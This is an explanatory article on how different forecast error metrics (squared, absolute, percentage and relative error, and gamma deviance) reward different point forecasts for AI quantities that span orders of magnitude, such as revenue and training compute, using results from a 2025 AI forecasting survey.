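# Error metrics for forecasts of AI quantities that span orders of magnitude

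## AI quantities, forecasts and scores

A forecast error metric measures how far a forecast was from the actual outcome. Researchers commonly use several such metrics to compare forecasting methods. When forecasts land within a few per cent of the outcome, it hardly matters whether the metric divides the error by the forecast or by the outcome. But many AI quantities grow several-fold in a year, and even a careful forecast of one can be wrong by a factor of two or ten. With errors that large, the choice of metric matters, and different metrics sometimes rank the same forecasts in opposite order.

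In a survey that closed in January 2025, the AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, asked people to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey also asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%.

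The misses of $14.4 billion for revenue and 1.375 percentage points for public concern can't be compared in their original units. Dividing each miss by its outcome gives the absolute percentage error (APE), which is 47% for revenue and 220% for public concern. Dividing by the forecast instead gives the relative error, which is 90% for revenue and 69% for public concern. The public concern forecast looks far worse by APE, but the revenue forecast looks worse by relative error, because the revenue forecast was too low and the public concern forecast was too high. When a forecast is too low, the outcome is the larger of the two numbers, so dividing by it makes the miss look smaller.

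### The 2025 AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which the AI Digest ran with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people remained after the organisers filtered the responses. The respondents were not representative of the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

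Seven questions asked for a quantity. Four more asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, and these need a different kind of score because the outcomes are yes or no. The forecast in each row is the median of the individual answers.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
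| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B |
| Americans naming technology as top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

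Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The starting value for revenue relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. With hindsight, Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 near $6.4 billion. Revenue grew about 6.5-fold from the figure respondents saw, but only about 4.8-fold from the better one. Many respondents had multiplied the starting value by two or three, so the outdated value lowered their forecasts. This explains only part of the error, since tripling $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion.

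The value used as the outcome can also change. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The 0.625% for public concern is an average of several monthly surveys by the polling company Gallup. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third on the survey's leaderboard, gives the December 2025 reading as 1% on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Using 1% as the outcome reduces the 2% forecast's overestimate from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 2, and its percentage error from 220% to 100%.

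The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast, 40% in the table, combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported a score of 24% for o3, up from a previous best of 2%. The median answer from before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median from after it was about 10% above.

### Four kinds of quantity

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth for leading language models at 5× a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The total rise since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. Training costs grow more slowly, at 3.5× a year, largely because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year.

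Small disagreements about the growth rate become large disagreements about the result. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. After six years, growth at 6× a year gives a result about eleven times larger than growth at 4×. People outside the companies also cannot observe the outcome directly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep their models' exact compute secret, and cites an estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known model. Forecasts of training compute usually resolve against estimates like this one.

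Revenue also grows by multiplication, though its growth rate can change within months. AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, or "run rate", which is typically one month's revenue times twelve. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put it at $65 billion at the end of July, already a sevenfold rise since the end of 2025, with the caveat that Anthropic and OpenAI may count revenue differently. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as roughly $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed in two months. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that this was about 20% below the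 company's internal expectations. The size of that error depends on the metric. Dividing the shortfall by the forecast, an implied $62.5 billion or so, gives 20%, while dividing it by the outcome gives 25%.

Most benchmark scores give the percentage of tasks that a system solves, so they cannot exceed 100%, and progress tends to follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution, so a system that does better than the expert's solution scores above 1. Epoch AI calculates a theoretical maximum of about 1.82. Some respondents forecast scores above that, apparently because they had not considered that there was a maximum.

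Adoption is reported either as a count, such as weekly users, which can multiply for years, or as a share, which cannot exceed 100%. A small share can still multiply as fast as a count. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The figure in the Gallup question is 0.45%, so one more American in two hundred would more than double it.

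### Point forecasts and the beliefs behind them

A point forecast is a single predicted number that summarizes the forecaster's predictive distribution, the full set of probabilities they assign to the possible values. The survey mainly collected point forecasts. Respondents could add an 80% interval, but only 57.7% of the intervals for revenue contained the outcome.

Anyone who summarizes a distribution with one number must choose which feature to report. The median is the value with half the probability on either side. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability. The two are equal for a symmetric bell curve. They usually differ for a quantity that cannot fall below zero but could be very large, because a small chance of a huge value raises the mean much more than the median.

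Cotra's own forecasts are a good example of such lopsided beliefs. For 2025 she had predicted about $17 billion in combined revenue, close to the survey median and just as far out. For December 2026 she gave a median of $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. That leaves $50 billion of room below the median and $190 billion above. (The latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic alone add up to about $131 billion, above her median and well within her range.)

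The standard way to model a belief like this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Equal ratios above and below the median are then equally likely: the chance that the outcome is more than double the median equals the chance that it is less than half. One parameter, sigma (σ), sets the width. It is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The mean lies above the median by a fixed factor:

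mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The mean of a lognormal forecast is further above the median when the forecaster is less certain. Real forecasts need not be exactly lognormal. Cotra's 80th percentile is 2.7 times her median, but her median is only 1.8 times her 20th percentile. These ratios would be equal in a lognormal, so her upper tail is longer than a lognormal's.

### Each metric has its own best forecast

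Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's revenue next year is equally likely to be $10 billion, $20 billion or $120 billion, and has to name a single number. The best forecast is the number that minimises the expected error given those beliefs, and here that number depends on the metric.

| Metric | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error (divide by the outcome) | $10B |
| Absolute error (size of the miss in dollars) | $20B |
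| Squared error (the miss in dollars, squared) | $50B |
| Relative error (divide by the forecast) | $120B |

In the first row, an answer of $10 billion gives percentage errors of 0%, 50% and 92% in the three cases, an average of 47%. An answer of $20 billion gives 100%, 0% and 83%, an average of 61%. A forecaster scored on this metric should therefore say $10 billion, the lowest value she thinks possible. Her beliefs are the same in every row, but under relative error she should say $120 billion.

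*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the mean of the predictive distribution minimizes expected squared error, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. Expected absolute percentage error is minimized by the median of a reweighted distribution that gives extra weight to small values, and expected relative error by the median of one that gives extra weight to large values.

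Gneiting also showed how badly evaluations go wrong when evaluators ignore this. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05, regardless of the data. The statistician had the best squared-error score, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist narrowly beat the others on absolute error and beat them by a wide margin on absolute percentage error, and the optimist came first on relative error.

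The statistician scored poorly because she reported a mean without being told that the evaluators were rewarding a different number, not because she lacked knowledge of the quantity. When Gneiting let her see each metric beforehand and adjust her forecast to it, she had the best score on all four metrics.

Gneiting offers two remedies. Whoever asks for the forecast can announce the metric in advance, or can ask for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the median, and score it with a metric for which that feature is the best answer. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) repeats the second remedy. If people are asked only for "a prediction", one may give a mean and another a median, and their scores will reflect, in part, who happened to guess the evaluator's metric.

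The AI Digest's published revenue question begins "What will be the sum of" and doesn't specify which feature of a forecaster's distribution to report, such as the median or the mean. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* treats each answer as the respondent's median, which makes absolute error a fair way to score it. Under absolute percentage error, a respondent who reported their true median would expect to score worse than someone with the same beliefs who reported a somewhat lower number.

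### A forecaster of the largest training run

The best forecast under a metric depends on what the forecaster believes, but resolved forecasts usually show only how large the miss was. So it helps to use an invented forecaster whose beliefs are known exactly. Suppose she must predict the compute of the largest AI training run at some future date, and her belief is lognormal with median M and a central 90% interval from M/10 to 10M.

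These numbers fix σ. In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, and one end of her interval is a factor of ten from the median, so

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 2.303 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

Her mean is therefore M × exp(1.40²/2), or about 2.66M. She gives the outcome roughly a 76% chance of falling below that mean and only about a 38% chance of landing within a factor of two of M.

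This forecaster is very uncertain. Disagreement over the past growth rate, between 4× and 6× a year, would not justify so wide an interval even six years ahead, so she must also be allowing for the trend to break. A real question about the same quantity, on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's page, is whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. If her M were that threshold, her interval would run from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, and her mean would be about 2.7×10^27 FLOP.

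## Squared and absolute error in the original units

The simplest way to score a forecast is to measure its error in the units of the quantity, such as dollars, FLOP or percentage points. The absolute error is the size of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, |forecast − outcome|. The squared error is the square of that difference, (forecast − outcome)². Averaging these over several forecasts gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE). Squared dollars are hard to interpret, so analysts usually report the square root of the MSE, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is in dollars again. RMSE and MSE always rank forecasters in the same order (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023, *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*).

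Four benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey are measured as the percentage of tasks solved. The median forecasts missed by 7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 20 on Cybench, 12.6 on OSWorld and 0.7 on FrontierMath. The MAE is 10.1 points, and the RMSE is higher, at 12.3 points, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest miss. Cybench, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* treats as the one clear failure among the benchmarks, accounts for half of the total absolute error and two-thirds of the total squared error.

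Academics use squared error much more often than business forecasters do. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that squared error was by far the most popular metric. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 forecasting papers used it. In three surveys of business forecasters published between 1995 and 2007, only 6% to 10% of respondents used squared error, while 20% to 36% used absolute error and 44% to 52% used absolute percentage error.

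### Why the mean and the median

A forecaster who reports x, and whose beliefs have a given mean and variance, can split her expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = (x − mean)² + variance

The variance reflects her uncertainty and doesn't depend on x. The other part is zero when x equals the mean, so the mean is the best forecast.

Suppose a forecaster scored on absolute error raises her forecast by one dollar. Every outcome above the forecast is now a dollar closer, and every outcome below it is a dollar further away. Raising the forecast therefore lowers her expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above it, so she should stop at the median. It makes no difference how far above the median the high outcomes are.

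The hypothetical forecaster of the largest training run, whose 90% interval runs from M/10 to 10M, should therefore report 2.66M under squared error and M under absolute error. The table gives her expected error for several possible answers.

| Her forecast | Expected absolute error | Square root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.66M | 7.10M |
| M/2 | 2.32M | 6.92M |
| M (median) | 2.23M | 6.79M |
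| 2M | 2.45M | 6.61M |
| 2.66M (mean) | 2.75M | 6.58M |

She would do better on absolute error by forecasting zero than by reporting her mean. Gneiting's "pessimist" beat his expert on absolute error for a similar reason. The median price was 0.455 times the mean, which the expert reported.

The squared-error column has a different problem, which is that its entries barely differ. Forecasting zero gives her an expected squared error only 8% higher than the best possible forecast does, because most of the error comes from outcomes that no single number could have anticipated. If she reports her mean, about 90% of her expected squared error comes from the 5% of cases in which the outcome exceeds 10M. Her score over a handful of questions would depend mainly on whether one of those rare cases came up.

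The mean is also harder to judge than the median. If this forecaster narrowed her interval to M/5 to 5M, her median would still be M, but her mean would drop from 2.66M to 1.61M.

### Large quantities dominate a pooled score

Evaluators normally average scores over many questions, and in the original units the largest quantities dominate the average. Suppose a forecaster predicts that one training run will cost $10 million and another $1 billion, and they actually cost $20 million and $1.1 billion. The first forecast was wrong by a factor of two, while the second was only about a tenth too low. Yet the squared error, in millions of dollars squared, is 100 for the first and 10,000 for the second.

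A perfect forecast for the small run would reduce the total squared error of 10,100 by 100, while cutting the miss on the large run from $100 million to $99 million would reduce it by 199. Absolute error has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the small run's miss contributes $10 million and the large run's contributes $100 million.

The Makridakis Competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 data series. According to *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988), methods that did well on mean squared error did so entirely because of a small number of the series, owing to differences in scale. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, concludes that RMSE is useful only if the expected squared error is about the same for every item, which is untrue when the items span several orders of magnitude.

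Pooling questions with different units is worse, because the ranking can then depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. The survey's median forecasts missed by $14.4 billion on revenue and 1.375 points on public concern. A hypothetical respondent who answered $20 billion and 10% would have missed by $10.4 billion and 9.375 points. With revenue in billions, the absolute errors sum to 15.8 for the median forecasts and 19.8 for the respondent, so the median forecasts rank ahead. With revenue in hundreds of millions, the sums are 145.4 and 113.4, and the respondent ranks ahead. One common fix is to divide each error by the error of a naive forecast, such as "no change".

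### Equal misses in the growth rate

Many AI forecasts start from a known value and a guess about the growth rate. Absolute error treats high and low guesses unequally. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, worked this out for epidemics, which also grow by multiplication. Suppose a quantity starts at y₀ and grows at an average continuous rate r for t years, reaching y₀ × exp(rt). One forecaster guesses a rate that is too high by ε and another guesses a rate that is too low by the same ε. Their absolute errors are

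too high: y₀ × exp(rt) × (exp(εt) − 1)

too low: y₀ × exp(rt) × (1 − exp(−εt))

The high guess's error is exp(εt) times the low guess's, and its squared error is exp(2εt) times as large.

Training compute shows the size of this effect. Growth of 5× a year multiplies compute by 125 in three years. With ε = 0.2, the low forecaster expects growth of about 4.1× a year and the high forecaster about 6.1×, roughly the ends of Epoch AI's interval. After three years, the low forecast is 69 times the starting value and the high forecast is 228 times. Their absolute errors are 56 and 103 times the starting value, so the high forecaster's error is 1.8 times as large as the low forecaster's. After six years it would be 3.3 times as large.

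If two people misjudge the growth rate equally badly in opposite directions, the one who guessed low gets the better score. A forecast can't go below zero, so a low guess can miss by at most the outcome itself, whereas a high guess can miss by any amount. Given her beliefs, a forecaster's best answer under absolute error is still the median, so she doesn't gain by shading it downward.

### When the total is what matters

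Squared and absolute error give more weight to large quantities, which is an advantage for some purposes. A company that pays for all its training runs loses more money from a 10% overrun on a $1 billion run than from a $10 million run that costs twice its forecast, so it should want the most accurate forecasts for its largest runs.

Budgeting is another reason to prefer the mean. The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, but medians and most likely values do not generally add up. If a laboratory plans ten training runs and is as uncertain about the cost of each as the hypothetical forecaster is about compute, adding the medians gives 10M, while the expected total is 26.6M. Fissler and his colleagues make the equivalent point for insurers, who need the expected cost of a whole portfolio of claims.

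Book (2004), in *How To Make Your Cost Estimate*, argued that for space and other high-technology projects, the sum of the most likely costs of the parts is almost certainly an underestimate of the actual cost. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives an example with seven cost items for an uncrewed aircraft. The most likely costs add up to $77 million per aircraft. Software accounts for $35.5 million of this, with a possible range of $32.3 million to $52.5 million. If each cost follows a triangular distribution between its minimum and maximum, peaking at the most likely value, the expected total is about $82 million. Over the 32 aircraft in the programme, the difference between the two totals is about $165 million, nearly all of it from software.

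Absolute error suits a buyer who pays the same penalty for each unit of surplus as for each unit of shortage. Someone contracting for a data centre's electricity rarely faces equal penalties. If each missing megawatt costs three times as much as each unused one, the order with the lowest expected cost is the 75th percentile of the buyer's probability distribution for demand, rather than the median. If that distribution is as wide as the hypothetical forecaster's, the 75th percentile is 2.57 times the median. Fissler and his colleagues recommend using the real cost of an error as the metric when it is known. Their example is a windmill owner whose electricity contract sets explicit prices for over- and undersupply.

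Epidemiologists have had the same argument about case counts. Many of them use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to full predictive distributions. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the score's emphasis on large outbreaks is desirable because these matter most for public health. They object that such a score gives almost no credit for predicting an upswing while the numbers are still low. The same objection applies to AI revenue, where a forecaster who spotted a small company's rapid growth early would reduce their dollar error by little compared with one who was slightly more accurate about the market leader.

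### Dividing squared error by the outcome

Coleman, who began this research at the US Census Bureau, looked for a compromise that would give large places more weight than small ones without letting them decide everything. He writes the penalty for a miss as

|forecast − outcome|^p × outcome^q

Squared error has p = 2 and q = 0, and absolute percentage error has p = 1 and q = −1. He requires p + q to be above zero, so that the same percentage miss counts for more on a larger quantity. For dividing up resources, he prefers p = 2 and q = −1, which is squared error divided by the outcome. He calls this the Webster–Sainte-Laguë rule, after a method of allocating seats in a legislature.

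If one quantity is 100 times as large as another and both forecasts miss by 10%, the error on the larger quantity counts 10,000 times as much under squared error, 100 times as much under Coleman's rule, and the same under percentage error. In the training-run example, Coleman's rule gives penalties of 5 for the small run and 9.1 for the large one.

Coleman compares his rule with MAPE on six hypothetical areas whose true values range from 100 to 100,000. In scenario 1, every estimate is off by 2%. In scenario 2, the estimates for the five largest areas are off by 1% and the smallest by 10%. In scenario 3, the largest area is off by 3%, the next four by 1.7%, and the smallest by 2%. The RMSE column is not Coleman's, but is computed from the same errors.

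| Scenario | MAPE | Squared error ÷ outcome (average) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 11.1 | 917 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.9 | 459 |
| 3 | 1.97% | 18.2 | 1,275 |

MAPE ranks scenario 3 first and scenario 2 last, and Coleman's rule reverses that order. His case for the rule is persuasive if the forecasts are population estimates that will determine how a government divides money, because an error of ten people in the smallest area shouldn't outweigh an improvement of a thousand in the largest.

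Dividing squared error by the outcome also has a statistical justification, but it fits AI poorly. If a population estimate is the sum of many independent pieces, one for each resident, its expected squared error grows in proportion to the population, so dividing by the population makes errors comparable across places of different sizes. Uncertainty about compute or revenue comes mostly from the growth rate, so the typical error grows in proportion to the quantity and the squared error grows with its square. Dividing once by the outcome therefore still lets the largest quantities dominate the score.

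The division also changes the best forecast to the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the expected value of 1/outcome. This follows from a general result of Gneiting's on weighted scores. For the hypothetical forecaster, the harmonic mean is 0.38M, about a seventh of her mean. It is lower because the division shrinks the penalty most when the outcome is huge, and those are the cases that justify a high forecast. An evaluator who adopted the rule to curb the influence of large quantities, but still wanted forecasters to report their means, would be encouraging them to report much lower numbers.

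### Gamma deviance

It is possible to remove the effect of scale and still have the mean as the best forecast. The gamma deviance of a forecast is

2 × (ln(forecast / outcome) + outcome / forecast − 1)

The QLIKE loss for a forecast x and outcome y is y/x − ln(y/x) − 1. It is zero for a perfect forecast and depends only on the ratio between forecast and outcome, so scores for forecasts in dollars and in FLOP are comparable. The expected score depends on x only through ln(x) + mean/x, where the mean is that of the outcome. The slope, 1/x − mean/x², is negative when x is below the mean and positive when x is above it, so the mean is the best forecast. Both the forecast and the outcome must be above zero.

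The survey's revenue forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast. The natural logarithm of 16/30.4 is −0.642, so the gamma deviance is 2 × (−0.642 + 1.9 − 1) = 0.52. The public concern forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, which gives a gamma deviance of 0.95.

Squared error, Poisson deviance and gamma deviance belong to one family, with the Poisson deviance between the other two. The Poisson deviance is 2 × (outcome × ln(outcome / forecast) + forecast − outcome). Much like Coleman's rule, it has the same unit as the quantity and scales in proportion to it, but the mean is still the best forecast under it. The table gives scores for the two training runs on all of these metrics.

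| Metric | $10M forecast, $20M outcome | $1B forecast, $1.1B outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error ($M²) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Absolute error ($M) | 10 | 100 |
| Squared error ÷ outcome ($M) | 5 | 9.1 |
| Poisson deviance ($M) | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Gamma deviance (no unit) | 0.61 | 0.009 |

Gamma deviance penalises low forecasts much more than high ones. A forecast of half the outcome scores 0.61, and a forecast of double the outcome scores 0.39. For errors of a factor of ten, the low forecast scores 13.4 and the high one 2.8. This asymmetry gives forecasters a reason to raise their forecasts to the mean. The hypothetical forecaster's expected score is 1.96 if she reports her mean and 3.33 if she reports her median, so gamma deviance penalises reporting the median far more clearly than squared error does.

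The guide by Fissler and colleagues includes an insurance example of this problem. They predicted the cost of about 82,000 workers' compensation claims and scored the models with gamma deviance. One model was a standard regression fitted to the logarithm of the cost. Converting its predictions back to money tends to give something nearer the median than the mean. The model scored 11.8 on new data, much worse than the 5.04 from predicting the same average cost for every claim. After they corrected its predictions for this bias, it scored 3.83. AI forecasters who extrapolate a straight line on a logarithmic chart are also, in effect, reporting medians, and would need a similar correction before anyone scored them this way.

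In finance the same metric is called QLIKE, sometimes without the factor of two or with other constants that don't affect rankings. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, studied forecasts of how much share prices will fluctuate. Nobody can observe this quantity directly, even afterwards, so analysts score the forecasts against a noisy stand-in. He proved that scoring against an unbiased stand-in gives the same expected ranking as scoring against the true value only for a certain class of metrics, all of which have the mean as their best forecast. Within that class, squared error is the only metric that depends solely on the difference between forecast and outcome, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio.

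Patton's result matters for training compute because the "outcome" there is usually an outsider's estimate. Squared error, unlike absolute error, protects against noise in that estimate, but only if the estimates are right on average in FLOP. That condition is hard to meet, since an estimate that is equally likely to be double or half the true value is 25% too high on average.

Metrics in this class would all put a forecaster who knew the true mean first, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Patton compared two standard methods on 2,500 daily forecasts for IBM shares. A method that gives recent days more weight scored better on QLIKE by a statistically significant margin, while a plain 60-day average scored better on squared error, though not significantly. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, showed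 that two metrics of this kind can produce completely contradictory rankings.

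## Percentage error and its reward for guessing low

Gamma deviance has no unit, but few readers would know how to interpret a score of 0.52. A percentage is easier to understand. The absolute percentage error (APE) is the size of the miss divided by the outcome, and its average over a set of forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Relative error divides the miss by the forecast instead. Because of these divisions, both APE and relative error suit only quantities above zero.

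Dividing each error by the outcome removes the problem of scale. In the earlier example of two training runs, the forecasts were $10 million and $1 billion, and the actual costs were $20 million and $1.1 billion. The APEs are 50% and 9%, so the MAPE is about 30%. Most of the error now comes from the small run, where the forecast was off by a factor of two.

MAPE became common in business some time after the early 1980s. A 1982 survey that Gneiting cites found only 9% of respondents using percentage error, a much smaller share than in later surveys. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, who forecast retail sales at the software company Blue Yonder, attribute its lasting popularity to "superficial simplicity" in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022). One of their complaints is that the metric favours biased forecasts.

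### A ceiling on one side only

The APE of a low forecast never exceeds 100%, because the forecast can miss by at most the whole outcome, while the APE of a high forecast has no limit. Relative error never exceeds 100% for forecasts that are too high, but has no limit for those that are too low.

| Forecast | APE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the outcome | 99% | 9,900% |
| One tenth of the outcome | 90% | 900% |
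| Half the outcome | 50% | 100% |
| Double the outcome | 100% | 50% |
| Ten times the outcome | 900% | 90% |
| One hundred times the outcome | 9,900% | 99% |

Under APE, a forecast that is ten times too low scores better than one that is double the actual value, with an error of 90% rather than 100%. Going from ten times too low to a hundred times too low raises the error by only nine percentage points, to 99%.

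This asymmetry is easy to overlook because APE treats equal misses above and below a known outcome the same. *Error measures*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives the example of an outcome of 10, for which forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an APE of 10%. Guessing low has an advantage only when the outcome is uncertain, because the same miss in dollars is a larger percentage of a small outcome than of a large one. Small outcomes therefore weigh most in the average, and low forecasts do best on them.

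Hyndman (2025) notes in *Errors on Percentage Errors* that the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong pointed out the asymmetry forty years earlier. Even so, Tofallis found in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that practitioners were generally unaware of the resulting bias.

### The best forecast is a reweighted median

The median is the best forecast under absolute error. APE is absolute error multiplied by 1/y, where y is the outcome. In an expected score, multiplying an outcome's penalty by 1/y has the same effect as multiplying its probability by 1/y. So to find the best forecast under APE, the forecaster can multiply each outcome's probability by 1/y, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and take the median. Gneiting proved more generally that a weight that depends only on the outcome can be moved from the metric into the forecaster's probabilities.

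Relative error takes one more step, because its divisor is the forecast x and not the outcome. Gneiting rewrites it as

|x − y| / x = y × |1/x − 1/y|

which is an absolute error between reciprocals, weighted by y. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of the values but leaves the same one in the middle. The best forecast is therefore the median after multiplying the probabilities by y.

In the earlier revenue example, $10 billion, $20 billion and $120 billion are equally likely. Reweighting by 1/y gives them weights of 63%, 32% and 5%, so the weighted median is $10 billion. Reweighting by y gives 7%, 13% and 80%, so the weighted median is $120 billion.

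*Tumbling dice* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company SAS, describes a dice demonstration that Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin devised. Each roll of a fair die stands for one period's demand, and the forecaster must forecast the same number every time. The average roll is 3.5. The table gives the expected scores for several forecasts.

| Constant forecast | Expected APE | Expected relative error |
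|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 250% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% |
| 3 | 61% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 43% |
| 4 | 81% | 38% |
| 5 | 110% | 37% |
| 6 | 145% | 42% |

The best forecast of a die roll is 2 under APE and 5 under relative error. Even a forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, has a lower average APE than a forecast of 3.5. Kolassa points out in *Shortcomings of the MAPE* that a die is symmetric, so the bias toward low forecasts doesn't depend on a skewed distribution. The outcomes only need to vary a lot compared with their average. SAS adds that forecasters whose only objective is a low MAPE will deliberately forecast too low, perhaps leaving the company chronically short of stock.

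### The lognormal case

For a lognormal belief the best forecasts have simple formulas. Let M be the median and z the natural logarithm of the outcome. The probability density of z is proportional to

exp(−(z − ln M)² / (2σ²))

Multiplying by 1/y is the same as multiplying by exp(−z). Completing the square in the exponent gives

exp(−(z − (ln M − σ²))² / (2σ²))

times a constant. This is another bell curve with the same width, whose centre has moved down by σ². Multiplying by y moves the centre up by σ² instead. The best forecasts are therefore

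- under APE: M × exp(−σ²)
- under relative error: M × exp(σ²)

The hypothetical forecaster of the largest training run has a σ of 1.40, so σ² is 1.96. She should forecast 0.14M under APE and 7.1M under relative error, a fifty-fold difference from the same beliefs. If her median M were 10^27 FLOP, the two forecasts would be 1.4×10^26 and 7.1×10^27 FLOP. She believes there is a 92% chance that the outcome will exceed the lower figure and a 92% chance that it will fall short of the higher one.

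| Her forecast | Expected APE | Expected relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | no limit |
| 0.14M | 84% | 1,800% |
| M (median) | 223% | 223% |
| 2.66M (mean) | 633% | 103% |
| 7.1M | 1,800% | 84% |

If she reports her median, her expected APE is more than twice what it would be if she reported a number close to zero. The number close to zero has a lower expected APE than the median for any lognormal belief whose 90% interval extends more than a factor of about 4.6 either side of the median. Forecasters that uncertain who report their medians should expect to lose a MAPE contest to someone who always forecasts close to zero.

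Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, uses a lognormal example to argue that better information doesn't remove the problem. His forecasters know the true distribution exactly and still give three different answers, depending on whether they are scored on squared, absolute or percentage error. For a median of 2.7 and σ = 1, Kolassa calculates a mean of 4.5 and a best forecast under APE of 1.0.

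Kolassa also notes that the best forecast for a lognormal distribution under APE is its mode, the point where the probability density peaks. The peak's position depends on the axis, so this doesn't justify calling 0.14M the "most likely" value. If the hypothetical forecaster draws her distribution on a logarithmic axis, it peaks at M.

Squaring the percentage errors, which some evaluators do to emphasise large misses, increases the bias. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under squared percentage error is the expected value of 1/y divided by the expected value of 1/y². For a lognormal this is M × exp(−1.5σ²), or 0.053M for the hypothetical forecaster. Under squared relative error, the best forecast would be 18.9M.

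### The bias grows with uncertainty

If the same forecaster narrowed her 90% interval to a factor of two either side of the median, her σ would be 0.42, and her best forecasts would be 0.84M under APE and 1.19M under relative error. The table gives the results for other widths.

| 90% interval | Best forecast under APE | Best forecast under relative error | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| M/1.1 to 1.1M | 0.997M | 1.003M | 1.01 |
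| M/1.5 to 1.5M | 0.94M | 1.06M | 1.13 |
| M/2 to 2M | 0.84M | 1.19M | 1.43 |
| M/5 to 5M | 0.38M | 2.60M | 6.8 |
| M/10 to 10M | 0.14M | 7.1M | 50 |

The incentive to guess low shrinks along with the bias. With the factor-of-two interval, lowering her forecast from the median to 0.84M reduces her expected APE from 36% to 33%. With the factor-of-ten interval, lowering it to 0.14M reduces her expected APE from 223% to 84%.

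When a forecast extrapolates a growth rate, the bias grows quickly with the horizon. If the forecaster is unsure of the average rate, σ grows in proportion to the number of years, so the exponent in the formula grows with the square of the number of years. For example, if training compute grows at a constant rate, and Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year describes the uncertainty about that rate, the best forecast under APE is 1.5% below the median after one year, 13% below it after three years and 42% below it after six.

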